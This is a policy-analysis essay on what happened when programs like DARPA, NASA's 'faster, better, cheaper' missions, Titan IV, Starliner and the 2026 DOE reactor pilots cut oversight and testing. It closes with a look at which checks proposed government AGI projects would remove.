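DARPA's projects fail often, and most of the failures are harmless. The Corona spy satellite program, which the agency helped run from the late 1950s, got no photographs from its first 13 flights because some carried no camera and the others failed. The fourteenth, in August 1960, returned photographs of the Soviet Union. Nobody was on board these flights, so the program lost a rocket and some time with each failure.

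DARPA's HTV-2 was an unmanned glider meant to cross the Pacific at about 13,000 miles per hour. On April 22, 2010, controllers lost contact with the first one nine minutes after it took off from California. A review board concluded that the glider had swung sideways more than engineers had predicted, which made it roll more than its controls could correct. Engineers moved the center of gravity and changed the angle of flight. The second glider, launched on August 11, 2011, did not have that problem, but large pieces of its outer shell peeled away, again about nine minutes into a planned 30-minute flight. DARPA ended the program that year, after spending roughly $300 million.

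This was an expensive failure, but it hurt nobody, and DARPA learned something from each flight. DARPA could also stop, a freedom NASA lacked after an accident because it had astronauts to fly and a space station to build. DARPA had promised no one a working weapon, so its managers had less reason to explain away a bad result.

DARPA deserves only part of the credit for the lack of injuries. The gliders flew from an Air Force base, where range safety rules require a way to end a flight that goes wrong and a flight path that stays away from people. The program manager could not waive these rules. The Congressional Research Service describes the second glider as exploding, but DARPA reported that an automatic safety system had brought it down in the ocean. HTV-2 was therefore under strict safety oversight, even though there was little oversight of whether the research was worth doing.

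The same division appears in biology. In Insect Allies, a program that DARPA was running by 2018, researchers used insects to carry viruses that would alter the genes of growing crops, for instance to protect them from drought or blight. An escape could have been hard to reverse. DARPA said that the work would stay inside secure greenhouses, that it would fund no open release, and that any real use would need approval from regulators, which were separate agencies.

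Outside rules don't always prevent accidents. In January 1995 the X-31, an experimental jet that DARPA had sponsored with Germany, crashed in California while NASA was running the test flights. The pilot ejected and survived. Ice had blocked an airspeed probe. Technicians had replaced the original probe with one that had no working heater, and the pilot did not know, which is the kind of mistake configuration control exists to prevent.

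Secrecy also explains why few of DARPA's accidents are famous. The agency's best-known aircraft project, Have Blue, proved that a plane could be nearly invisible to radar. Lockheed built two, and both crashed, in 1978 and 1979. Both pilots survived, but injuries from the first crash ended one man's career as a test pilot. The government kept the planes secret for years, so neither crash damaged DARPA's reputation at the time.

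### Three nuclear explosions in space

Operation Argus is the exception to the pattern of small, contained experiments. Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, suggested that a nuclear explosion high above the Earth would release electrons that the Earth's magnetic field would trap. A strong enough belt of them might disable Soviet missiles passing through it. ARPA, only months old, took charge of testing the idea. President Eisenhower approved the tests, and ARPA and the armed services organized them in about five months, before a pause in nuclear testing began at the end of October 1958.

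A Navy ship in the South Atlantic launched three rockets, on August 27, August 30 and September 6. Each carried a warhead of one to two kilotons, about a tenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The task force had nine ships and about 4,500 people, who received negligible radiation doses. Satellites detected the artificial belts, which faded within weeks and were much too weak to stop a missile. The public learned of the tests in March 1959, when the *New York Times* reported them.

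By the usual measures, Argus was a great success for light oversight. A larger committee might have taken a year and missed the deadline. But nobody could have removed the electrons once the warheads had exploded. The experiment's safety depended on a calculation by a small, secret group. The same was true when Manhattan Project scientists asked whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Argus's small warheads provided some margin for error.

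The next large American test in space had a smaller margin for error. On July 9, 1962, other agencies exploded Starfish Prime, a 1.4-megaton warhead about 800 times as powerful as an Argus shot, some 250 miles above the Pacific. The radiation was stronger and lasted longer than experts had expected. It crippled at least six satellites, including Britain's first, and some of it persisted for years. The government had gone ahead with Starfish despite far more public argument than Argus faced, including protests from scientists abroad.

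Starfish shows that experts could badly misjudge this kind of experiment even after three successful trials, so the good outcome of Argus is poor evidence that five months of preparation was enough. Starfish does not show that Argus was reckless, because the two explosions differed so much in size.

### Weedkiller in Vietnam

In 1961 ARPA began Project AGILE, a research program on fighting guerrillas. One of its ideas was to kill the vegetation that hid them. On August 10, a helicopter sprayed herbicide along a road in South Vietnam's highlands in the first of a series of trials. President Kennedy approved wider use that November, and the Air Force began regular spraying in January 1962, in what became Operation Ranch Hand.

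American forces had sprayed nearly 20 million gallons of herbicide by the time the spraying ended in 1971. More than half was Agent Orange, which contained a highly toxic dioxin left over from manufacturing. The US National Academies have found sufficient evidence linking the herbicides to several cancers, including non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Estimates of the number of Vietnamese harmed vary widely, but millions lived in sprayed areas.

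AGILE's trials were small, and ARPA could have stopped them at any time. Almost all the damage came after the technology moved to the Air Force, which sprayed far more of the chemicals for nine years. Reviewers who considered only whether the trials were safe would probably have approved them, because the chemicals resembled weedkillers that American farmers already used.

More layers of approval did not help either. The State Department, the Pentagon and the White House all reviewed the decision to spray on a large scale, but officials worried mainly that enemies would accuse the United States of chemical warfare. German researchers had identified the dioxin as the cause of a skin disease among chemical workers in 1957, so a toxicologist who knew that work could have warned them. The strongest warning came later, from tests for the National Cancer Institute that found that one of Agent Orange's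 two ingredients caused birth defects in mice. The government disclosed the results in 1969, and the military suspended its use of Agent Orange in April 1970.

DARPA is still badly placed to notice this kind of harm, because it funds prototypes and leaves others to turn them into working systems. The Congressional Research Service reports that congressional auditors first complained in 1974 about poor records of what happened to DARPA's technologies, and later found the data too inconsistent to judge its overall success in passing them on. Without reliable records of which technologies were adopted, DARPA will also have trouble tracing the damage they do.

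DARPA has since added some ethical review. By 2014 it required managers of neuroscience programs to consult an independent panel on ethical, legal and social questions from the start of a project. It now also has a visiting scholar who advises program managers across the agency. Such advice might have led AGILE's managers to ask what would happen if the Air Force sprayed a whole province, but an adviser can't stop a program. Critics of Insect Allies raised a similar concern in *Science* in 2018. They were less worried about insects escaping from a greenhouse than about someone simplifying the method into a weapon against crops, which no greenhouse could prevent.

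### The program Congress stopped

DARPA began Total Information Awareness in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. The agency wanted to build tools that could search vast numbers of travel, purchase and other records for signs of a terrorist plot. John Poindexter, a retired admiral whose conviction in the Iran-Contra scandal had been overturned on appeal, ran the office in charge.

Civil liberties groups and members of Congress objected that the system would let the government spy on ordinary Americans. In February 2003 Congress restricted the program's funds and said the program should not produce tools for use against Americans without consultation and clear privacy protections. DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness in May. Poindexter resigned in August, after a separate outcry over a proposed market for betting on events such as assassinations. At the end of September,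 Congress cut off the program's funds and closed the office.

No accident had occurred, and nobody can say whether the finished system would have caught terrorists or mainly harmed innocent people. But Congress acted while the work was still research, which it did not do with herbicides. It could act that early largely because DARPA had described its aims on a public website, whereas AGILE's trials took place in a distant war where few outsiders could follow them.

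The victory was also incomplete. A classified part of the same law let some of the research continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists reported in 2006 that parts of it had moved to an office at the National Security Agency. Congress could end a DARPA program much more easily than it could keep other agencies from continuing the work.

### How much a clean record can prove

If DARPA has run about 300 projects at a time since 1958, each lasting four years, it has started about 75 a year, or roughly 5,000 in total. If none of them caused a catastrophe during the research itself, the average risk per project is probably below about 1 in 1,700, at 95 percent confidence. But most of those projects, such as speech recognition software, could never have caused one. If only 50 could have, the absence of catastrophes is compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 17 for each of them.

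DARPA's approach to failure also stops working when the damage is irreversible. The agency expects many projects to fail and relies on a few successes to make up for them. That is sensible when a failure can cost at most $14 million a year. If each of 300 projects instead carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent, widespread harm, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), and successes elsewhere would not make up for it.

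DARPA is good evidence that a program can do without peer review, standard contracts and long chains of approval as long as its experiments are small and somebody else enforces the safety rules. It doesn't show how a program would fare without outside enforcement, because HTV-2 and Insect Allies both had it. Argus came closest to an irreversible experiment under DARPA's own control, and its three explosions are far too few to justify copying it. A program with more dangerous experiments could still let its managers choose research as freely as DARPA's do, but it would need the equivalent of a range safety officer, someone who can stop a test and doesn't work for those managers.

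## What happened when programs cut procurement rules and oversight on purpose?

Some programs started with many procurement and oversight rules and deliberately dropped them, whereas DARPA never had many to drop. Their records let us compare similar work before and after the change. These cases are the closest thing to an experiment on bureaucratic friction, though budgets, staff and technology usually changed along with the rules.

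### What the rules cost

In 1994 the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand and the consultancy TASC studied ten contractors' plants to estimate how much the Pentagon's regulations added to the cost of its contracts. Their estimate was about 18 percent of the contractors' own costs, excluding purchased materials. It relied heavily on reports from the contractors, who wanted fewer rules. It also left out the benefits of regulation, such as exposing bad welds. RAND researchers who reviewed such estimates in 2001 expected real reforms to save only a few percent.

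The most expensive rule in the estimate was the military's quality standard, MIL-Q-9858A, which accounted for 1.7 of the 18 percentage points. A law that makes contractors disclose their cost data came next, at 1.3. The quality standard required contractors to inspect parts, keep records and correct recurring defects, which could prevent accidents. The Pentagon canceled the standard in 1996 in favor of commercial ones.

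The 18 percent figure is still useful for judging missions without a crew. A spacecraft that costs $118 million with the rules would cost $100 million without them, or about 15 percent less. If the mission was almost certain to succeed with the rules, dropping them saves money overall unless it raises the chance of failure by more than about 15 percentage points.

### Faster, better, cheaper

Daniel Goldin, who became NASA's administrator in 1992, thought the agency's planetary missions had become too slow and expensive. Under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", small teams built small spacecraft with tight budgets and much less formal reporting. *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* (Ward, 2010) describes how engineers on NEAR, an asteroid probe, gave three-minute reports and used a 12-line schedule. NEAR launched 27 months after NASA funded it and cost $122 million instead of the expected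 $200 million. Mars Pathfinder, which carried the first rover to work on another planet, cost a fifteenth as much as the Viking mission of the 1970s. But Viking did much more, with two orbiters and two landers that worked for years.

Nine of the first ten missions succeeded, but four of the five in 1999 failed. Ward counts 10 successes out of 16 overall. The six failures include a satellite called Clark, which NASA canceled before launch when its cost grew by more than 15 percent. Breaking Defense describes the cancellation as the system working as intended. Without Clark, the record is 10 out of 15.

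Ward argues that success per dollar matters more than success per attempt. All 16 projects together cost less than Cassini, a mission to Saturn that cost about $3.3 billion, so each success cost less than $330 million on average, including the cost of the failures. This is a good argument for building cheap spacecraft, but Cassini was worth more than one small mission because it studied Saturn for 13 years and delivered a probe to the surface of Saturn's largest moon.

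Ari Koeppel and Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society made a fairer comparison by counting highly cited papers from 90 NASA missions launched since 1994. Missions that cost between $250 million and $750 million produced the most of these papers per dollar, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. Universe Today reports that no planetary mission in the study's cheapest category has worked. Citations are a crude measure and tend to favor older missions, but the results suggest that cutting costs helped up to a point, beyond which missions failed too often to be good value.

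All five missions that failed in flight had skipped a fairly ordinary precaution:

| Mission | What went wrong | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, 1997 | It spun out of control overnight, with no controllers on duty | A night shift |
| WIRE, 1999 | Its telescope cover came off too early, and its coolant boiled away | A detailed peer review of the electronics |
| *Mars Climate Orbiter*, 1999 | Navigators used thruster data in the wrong units | An end-to-end check of the navigation software |
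| *Mars Polar Lander*, 1999 | Its engines probably shut down above the surface | Repeating a test of the landing legs |
| Deep Space 2, 1999 | Two small probes never sent a signal from Mars | A full impact test of a complete probe |

*Mars Climate Orbiter* is the best known of these. Lockheed Martin's software reported the craft's small thruster firings in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software read the figures as newton-seconds. The navigators therefore underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of about 4.5. They meant the craft to pass 226 kilometers above Mars, but it came in at about 57 kilometers, low enough for the atmosphere to destroy it. The written specification required metric units, and nobody had checked that the software complied.

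The navigators had noticed for months that their figures disagreed. They discussed this by email instead of filing the form JPL used to report anomalies, and the investigators thought this was part of why the problem wasn't caught. Unlike an email, a form stays open until someone answers it. The navigation team was also understaffed and handling other Mars missions at the same time.

Engineers tested *Mars Polar Lander*'s legs with the touchdown sensors wired incorrectly, so the false landing signal didn't show up. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. To save money, the project had also left out equipment for sending data during the descent, so nobody can be sure what happened.

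An inquiry into the Mars program, led by Thomas Young, a former president of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, found that NASA had underfunded the orbiter and lander by at least 30 percent. NASA had spent $193 million developing the two spacecraft, so the shortfall was at least about $60 million or $80 million, depending on whether the 30 percent refers to what NASA spent or what it should have spent. Losing both spacecraft wasted about $328 million, including launch and operations. The extra money would have paid off if it had lowered the chance of losing both by 18 to 25 percentage points.

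Ward points out that if the whole approach were flawed, the failures should have been spread evenly over the decade. Chance is a poor explanation for the cluster. If the five in-flight failures had been randomly distributed among the 15 missions, there would be less than a 2 percent chance of at least four occurring in the last five missions. But three of the four failures in 1999 had closely linked causes. The orbiter and lander shared a budget and a management team, and the Deep Space 2 probes traveled on the lander. NASA had tried to build the orbiter and lander for about the price of one craft, which suggests that their unusually tight budget did more damage than the approach as a whole.

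*Phoenix* is the best test of this explanation. After the losses, NASA canceled a similar lander planned for 2001 and stored the hardware. Engineers later used it to build *Phoenix* and tested the new lander much more heavily, which exposed further faults that could have destroyed it. *Phoenix* landed safely in 2008. It cost about $420 million, roughly as much after inflation as the two lost spacecraft together, even though much of the hardware already existed. A single safe landing may be partly luck, but the faults that engineers found beforehand are direct evidence that the extra checks were useful.

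### Three Titans in a row

The Pentagon also cut its checks on rockets and satellites in the 1990s. The Gillette Procedures of 1955 had mostly removed approvals for budgets and buildings, but these later reforms removed people who examined hardware. Under a policy called Total System Performance Responsibility, officials told a contractor what a system had to do and let the contractor decide how to build and check it. The Air Force reduced its engineering staff and moved from "oversight", in which officials inspect and approve work, to "insight", in which they mostly monitor it.

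Three consecutive launches of the Titan IV, the military's largest rocket, failed between August 1998 and April 1999. *Air Force releases space launch review results* (Getsy, 1999) puts the losses at nearly $3 billion and reports that investigators blamed deficiencies in engineering and workmanship.

- On August 12, 1998, damaged wiring interrupted power to the guidance system, and the rocket broke up with a spy satellite on board.
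- On April 9, 1999, technicians' tape kept an electrical connector from coming apart. The two halves of an upper stage failed to separate properly, which stranded a missile-warning satellite in a useless orbit.
- On April 30, an upper stage lost control because of a typing error in its software and left a military communications satellite in the wrong orbit.

The typing error got through even though a separate company was responsible for verifying the software. An engineer had entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 in a filter that helped the upper stage control its roll. The company confirmed that the program worked but did not check the numbers loaded for this flight, because nobody had given it that job. Engineers at the launch site noticed odd roll readings and raised them with colleagues, but no one resolved the question before launch.

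Titan IV's record changed sharply twice:

| Period | Launches | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| June 1989 to May 1998 | 24 | 1 |
| August 1998 to April 1999 | 3 | 3 |
| May 1999 to October 2005 | 12 | 0 |

If the risk had stayed at 1 in 24, the chance of three particular launches in a row all failing would have been about 1 in 14,000. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the many places such a streak could have started. The recovery is weaker evidence, because the rocket had failed in 4 of its first 27 launches, and at that rate it would still have had a 15 percent chance of 12 successes in a row.

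Young also led Lockheed Martin's review of its rocket and missile failures (Lockheed Martin 1999). According to Warwick, the review blamed an "inappropriate emphasis on cost". It recommended making engineers more accountable for their own hardware and software, ensuring that independent verification was truly independent, and testing equipment the way it would fly. Boeing received similar advice about systems engineering and suppliers after two failures of its new commercial rocket, Delta III (Boeing 1999). The Air Force's Broad Area Review, which covered both companies' launches, made 19 recommendations, including clearer accountability for mission success, more government engineering support and more oversight of the next generation of rockets.

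There are other explanations. Lockheed Martin was formed in a 1995 merger and Titan IV was due for retirement, so experienced people were leaving regardless of the rules. Delta III was new, and new rockets often fail. More government involvement can also distract from basic checks, as Eleazer's *Launch failures* shows with an earlier Atlas launch. Retired officials pushed for untested changes to the rocket, and the program office spent so much time in meetings about those changes that nobody pressed for a simple inspection of a repaired engine, which would have revealed the critical fault.

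The next generation of rockets, Atlas V and Delta IV, flew about 145 times between 2002 and 2025. Two flights left their payloads in lower orbits than planned, but none destroyed its payload. Getsy gives the historical reliability of American launches as 94 to 95 percent. If each flight of the new rockets had had a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of two or fewer failures would have been only about 2 percent. The independent checks probably contributed to this record, although the new rockets also had simpler designs and better engines. The rockets were also expensive. In the early 2010s the Pentagon paid the company that built both of them roughly $1 billion a year to maintain its ability to launch, on top of the price of the rockets.

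The damage to satellite programs took longer to appear. A Pentagon panel that Young led in 2003 found that cost had replaced mission success as the main concern, that the government's ability to manage programs had seriously eroded, and that the 1990s policy had marginalized its program managers. One of the panel's examples was SBIRS, a system of missile-warning satellites. The reform was meant to save money, but the cost of SBIRS grew from about $4 billion to more than $17 billion, and the first of its main satellites launched in 2011, about nine years late. The panel also blamed unrealistic budgets and constantly changing requirements, so weaker oversight was only part of the problem.

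The Pentagon made a similar choice with missile defense in 2002, when it exempted the new Missile Defense Agency from the usual rules for setting requirements and buying weapons. President Bush wanted interceptors in place by 2004, and the agency met that date by installing them before it finished testing them. Two tests of a newer version failed in 2010. Fixing and retesting it cost more than $1 billion, partly because the agency had already put several in the ground. The interceptors have hit their targets in slightly more than half of all tests since 1999. Intercepting a missile in space is very difficult, and the record was mixed before the exemption too, so the expensive repairs are better evidence of the exemption's effects than the test failures are.

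### A much cheaper rocket

NASA had more success with a different kind of cut. Before the shuttle retired, NASA began paying companies to deliver cargo to the International Space Station instead of designing and owning the vehicles itself. It funded development through agreements much like DARPA's other transactions and paid a fixed amount when a company reached a milestone. The companies made most of the design decisions and paid for most overruns.

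In 2011 NASA used a cost model to estimate that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost about $4 billion under the agency's traditional methods, or $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent about $300 million, plus $90 million on a smaller rocket whose technology it reused. The model relied on the costs of earlier government projects, so it could easily have overestimated what a determined NASA team would have spent.

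Procurement rules can explain only a small part of a thirteenfold cost difference, because even an 18 percent surcharge would raise $300 million to just $354 million. SpaceX also made most of its own parts, used nearly the same engine on both stages and employed a small staff who worked very long hours. A government program that copied only SpaceX's contract would probably save much less.

Falcon 9 had flown more than 500 times by the end of 2025. It lost its main payload twice in flight and once on the launch pad, a failure rate of about 0.6 percent, far better than the historical 5 or 6 percent. SpaceX therefore achieved high reliability without the government managing its design, but two of the losses involved checks that SpaceX had skipped or relaxed:

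- In June 2015 a metal part inside a fuel-system tank broke, and the rocket disintegrated on its way to the space station. NASA's review criticized SpaceX for using an industrial-grade part in such a critical place without adequate testing.
- In September 2016 a rocket exploded during fueling for an engine test. The customer's satellite, worth about $200 million, was already on top, which saved time before launch. SpaceX afterwards stopped carrying customers' satellites during these tests.

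Another supplier, Orbital Sciences, lost a cargo rocket in October 2014 when an engine built decades earlier in the Soviet Union exploded. Nobody died in any of these accidents. NASA could tolerate early failures because it began with cargo, and Falcon 9 had flown more than 80 times before it carried astronauts.

NASA also kept some demanding checks. It wanted the final version of the rocket to fly seven times without significant design changes before carrying a crew. The Air Force assigned about 150 people to certify Falcon 9 for military satellites and spent more than $60 million, a small sum compared with the loss of even one $1 billion satellite.

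### Starliner

In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing a $4.2 billion fixed-price contract to carry astronauts and SpaceX a $2.6 billion one. By June 2026 SpaceX's Crew Dragon had completed 12 crewed missions under the program, according to *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary from the agency's inspector general. Boeing's Starliner was still not certified to carry crews. Both companies had the same kind of contract, so the contract type alone cannot explain the difference.

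On Starliner's first test flight, flown without a crew in December 2019, the spacecraft's clock was set incorrectly, so it burned too much propellant and could not reach the space station. NASA and Boeing investigated two software errors and a communications problem. Boeing had tested the software in separate pieces instead of simulating the whole mission from launch to docking, even though Young's 1999 review had warned Lockheed Martin against this sort of shortcut. Before a second attempt in 2021, 13 of the spacecraft's 24 oxidizer valves stuck shut. Starliner reached the station in 2022, but several thrusters failed on the way.

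Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew on Starliner in June 2024. As it approached the station, more thrusters failed, and the spacecraft could not fully control its movement for a time. The crew and controllers recovered enough thrusters to dock. NASA eventually brought Starliner back without a crew, and the two astronauts returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, more than nine months after leaving on a mission planned to last 8 to 14 days.

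NASA's investigators blamed hardware failures, incomplete testing, leadership and culture. NASASpaceflight (2026) gives the findings in detail:

- NASA's "limited-touch" approach left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft to certify it for people.
- Boeing had let the propulsion system operate outside the conditions for which it had qualified the hardware.
- Investigations of the earlier flights often stopped at the immediate cause, or accepted a fault as unexplained.
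- More than thirty scheduled launch attempts produced schedule pressure and "decision fatigue".
- Managers wanted so badly to have two ways of reaching the station that this affected how they discussed risk.

NASA took 21 months to classify the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The classification partly reflects cost, which exceeded the $2 million threshold a hundredfold, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

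NASA had given up some access to information and failed to use the access it had kept. The inspector general found that NASA did not exercise its limited contractual rights to Boeing's flight simulator data, so it never fully analyzed failures in the simulations. NASA was overconfident because Boeing had long experience and was using parts that had flown before. After the 2019 flight, a NASA manager acknowledged that the agency had paid closer attention to SpaceX, whose methods were less familiar. SpaceX produced the better spacecraft. It may simply have been the better company, but the result is also consistent with scrutiny helping.

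Some protections worked. After the *Columbia* accident, NASA had given its engineering and safety offices more independence, and in August 2024 they joined the other offices in recommending that Starliner return without its crew, although Boeing thought the spacecraft was safe. Starliner landed successfully, but another thruster failed on the way down, which left it with less backup than NASA wanted. The decision may have been a wrongful hold in the sense that the crew would probably have survived, but with a safer ride available, even a small extra risk would have been hard to justify.

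The safer ride existed only because NASA had paid for two different spacecraft, the kind of overlap that Landau defended. The same policy encouraged managers to put a crew on Starliner before it was ready, since admitting that it wasn't would have left NASA with only one usable spacecraft. The two cargo ships now in service give NASA less backup than they appear to, because both depend on Falcon 9, as NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy* notes. A fault in that rocket could ground both, along with Crew Dragon.

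The contracts did save taxpayers money, because Boeing absorbed most of Starliner's extra costs, which had passed $2 billion by 2025. Under a traditional contract, the government would have paid them. But a company that is losing money has a reason to resist more tests, so NASA needed enough technical expertise of its own to insist on them.

### Reactors by the Fourth of July

In the most recent case, President Trump ordered the Energy Department in May 2025 to approve at least three experimental nuclear reactors, with the goal of starting them by July 4, 2026. Companies would build and pay for the reactors, and the department would authorize them in place of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which normally licenses commercial reactors. The department then rewrote its internal safety orders and shared them with the companies but not the public. *The Trump administration has secretly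 rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) revealed the changes in January 2026.

The new orders were about a third as long as the old ones, with more than 750 pages gone. Some of the main changes were:

- The department removed the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which requires operators to stay below the legal limit when they can.
- Each critical safety system no longer needs an engineer with personal responsibility for understanding it.
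- Seven security directives totaling over 500 pages became one 23-page order, without detailed rules on guards' training and working hours.
- An order that had prohibited most radioactive discharges into sewers now says they "should be avoided".
- A worker can receive a higher dose before an official accident investigation becomes mandatory.

The length of the rules is a poor measure of the protection they provided, and some of them had serious critics. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that the radiation principle was worth reconsidering because people had often applied it too strictly. Removing it could reduce the cost of shielding and let employees work longer near a reactor. But any resulting cancers might take decades to appear, as they did among Manhattan Project workers. It is less clear what the department gains by no longer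 requiring an engineer to be responsible for each safety system. That requirement resembles the personal accountability that Lockheed Martin's review recommended strengthening after the Titan failures.

Cutting detail may not save much time. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, said contractors could learn how to comply from the old orders, so removing them creates confusion as well as flexibility. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, worried that companies following the looser orders could break environmental laws still in force.

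About 30 Energy Department experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC review the 11 designs, which come from 10 companies. Each company also has a "concierge team" that works to speed its application and reports directly to the energy secretary. Brumfiel notes that senior officials could use this arrangement to pressure the reviewers. The secretary also has a deadline to meet, so none of the reviewers has the independence from the program that the Navy gives its engineers. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

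The department published the orders in February. It said they would speed up authorization "while maintaining safety and security standards", according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the department was slashing the procedures normally used to establish that the reactors were safe. In January the department had also proposed relaxing some worker safety rules for these projects, including standards for welding and respirators. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOE proposes changes to its worker safety and health regulations* (2026) describes the aim as speeding up review and deployment while still protecting workers.

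The program met its deadline. *Red, white and glowing blue* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that three reactors reached criticality in June, including one that Valar Atomics had built in a tentlike structure in the Utah desert. A fourth, Aalo-X in Idaho, followed on July 4, eight months after its builders broke ground, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Huff had said that research reactors typically take at least two years to build. In August, Oklo's reactor in Texas became the fifth to reach criticality and the first on private land (Patel, 2026, *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*). By then, the department had also approved the safety design of an underground reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

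These startups show that the department can authorize a reactor quickly, but they test safety very little. Aalo-X reached criticality at "zero power", meaning the chain reaction sustained itself but produced almost no heat. The department planned demonstration reactors that would not produce power, according to Exchange Monitor's *Up to 4 pilot reactors to go critical by July*. Fuel in such a reactor has accumulated very little radioactive waste and cannot melt from its own leftover heat, so a major release is close to impossible. Some problems appear only at higher power, as xenon poisoning did at Hanford.

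By December 2026 the five reactors had been operable for a combined total of less than 2.5 reactor-years. Even if such reactors had serious accidents as often as once every 100 reactor-years, there would be about a 97 percent chance of none so far. A record without serious accidents would therefore be almost no evidence about how the new rules affect safety.

The experiment may expand before anyone knows the result. In April the NRC proposed a shorter path to commercial licenses for designs that the Energy Department or the Pentagon had approved, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE-NE’s handling of failed CFPP*. Reusing a sound review would avoid duplication, but if the first reviewers had missed a fault, the NRC would be more likely to miss it too because it would be relying on their work.

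### Which cuts did harm

Changing how the government paid for things did little visible harm. Fixed prices, payment by milestone and company ownership of the design worked well for Falcon 9 and Crew Dragon. The early "faster, better, cheaper" missions did well with short reports and simple schedules. These programs are little evidence that ordinary procurement paperwork prevents accidents as a by-product. The military quality standard is a partial exception, because reformers counted it as a cost of regulation even though its purpose was to find bad parts.

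Cuts to testing and independent technical checks did much more damage. On the Mars missions and Titan IV, investigators identified a particular number, wire or test that someone should have checked. The evidence from Starliner is a little weaker, because Boeing had other problems, but NASA's investigators concluded that the agency knew too little about the spacecraft. In each case the missing work would have cost far less than the failure.

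The harm also came late. "Faster, better, cheaper" had nine successes in its first ten missions, and the Pentagon's reforms were several years old when the Titans began to fail. At first, a program can still rely on engineers who learned their habits under the old rules and on hardware that earlier inspectors checked. Managers may also treat early successes as permission to cut further. The first few years under the reactor rules could likewise make them look safer than they are.

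## Which checks would a streamlined government AGI project remove?

The United States has no declared government AGI project as of December 2026, although some official names suggest otherwise. On September 29, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so the new term often just means ordinary AI. The Super Intelligence Force is a group of officials, including Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

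The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, involves 15 federal agencies, according to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects by July 2026, an average of about $18 million each, which is roughly the scale of a DARPA project. Even this sum is contentious, and Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has had to rebut reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission, according to Zhang.

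The Pentagon mostly adopts models that companies have already built. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the first five months, and that the Pentagon expanded classified work with eight companies in May 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command also used Anthropic's Claude to help generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this year's campaign against Iran.

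A streamlined AGI project therefore exists only in proposals, which differ a great deal in the checks they would remove.

### The commission's call for a race

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-like program and suggested two ways to speed it up. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI equipment the highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

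Both measures cut purchasing friction, and similar cuts did little visible harm in spaceflight. But the commission didn't specify a safety reviewer, a required test or a condition for stopping. Congress could add these by law. If it didn't, the program's managers would decide how much checking to do while under instructions to win a race.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a fuller account in 2024 in *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defense contracts, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

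Aschenbrenner would do without slow regulation. He expects the last stretch before superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to change every week. Managing it would be less like "spending a few years doing careful evaluations" and more like fighting a war. He would keep or add several other checks:

- Congress would have a role, partly to provide checks and balances, and the Senate would confirm key officials. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and advises against repeating that.
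- A government chain of command would replace the judgment of individual company heads.
- Researchers would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.
- Allied democracies would join the work and help to restrain how the United States used the results.

These checks guard mainly against spies and the abuse of power, and none is designed to find faults in the AI itself. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders learning that China has stolen their model just as they must decide, with ambiguous safety measurements, whether to delay the next training run by three months. In his account, nobody has the authority to insist on the delay, and no measurement would trigger it automatically.

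Haste is a poor reason to leave out a limit agreed in advance, because applying one takes almost no time. *Challenger*'s managers, for instance, obeyed their written limit on wind but had none for cold seals. Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger for unforeseen dangers, since nobody can write a limit for those.

The merger would end the commercial race among American companies, which gives each of them a reason to skip tests, but it would also remove rival teams that might notice each other's mistakes. The secrecy could separate the remaining researchers from outside experts, as it did at Oak Ridge. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that the government would be competent, and he writes that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

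### Gladstone AI's superintelligence project

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, tried to fill in some of those details. The two brothers run Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists. They would drop or weaken four things:

- Standard security clearances take too long, so private firms would do the background checks.
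- Yearly budgets would give way to "no-year" money, which stays available until the project spends it. The brothers acknowledge that Congress would give up some of its power.
- Companies, not officials, would run the work day to day. The Energy Department would probably supervise.
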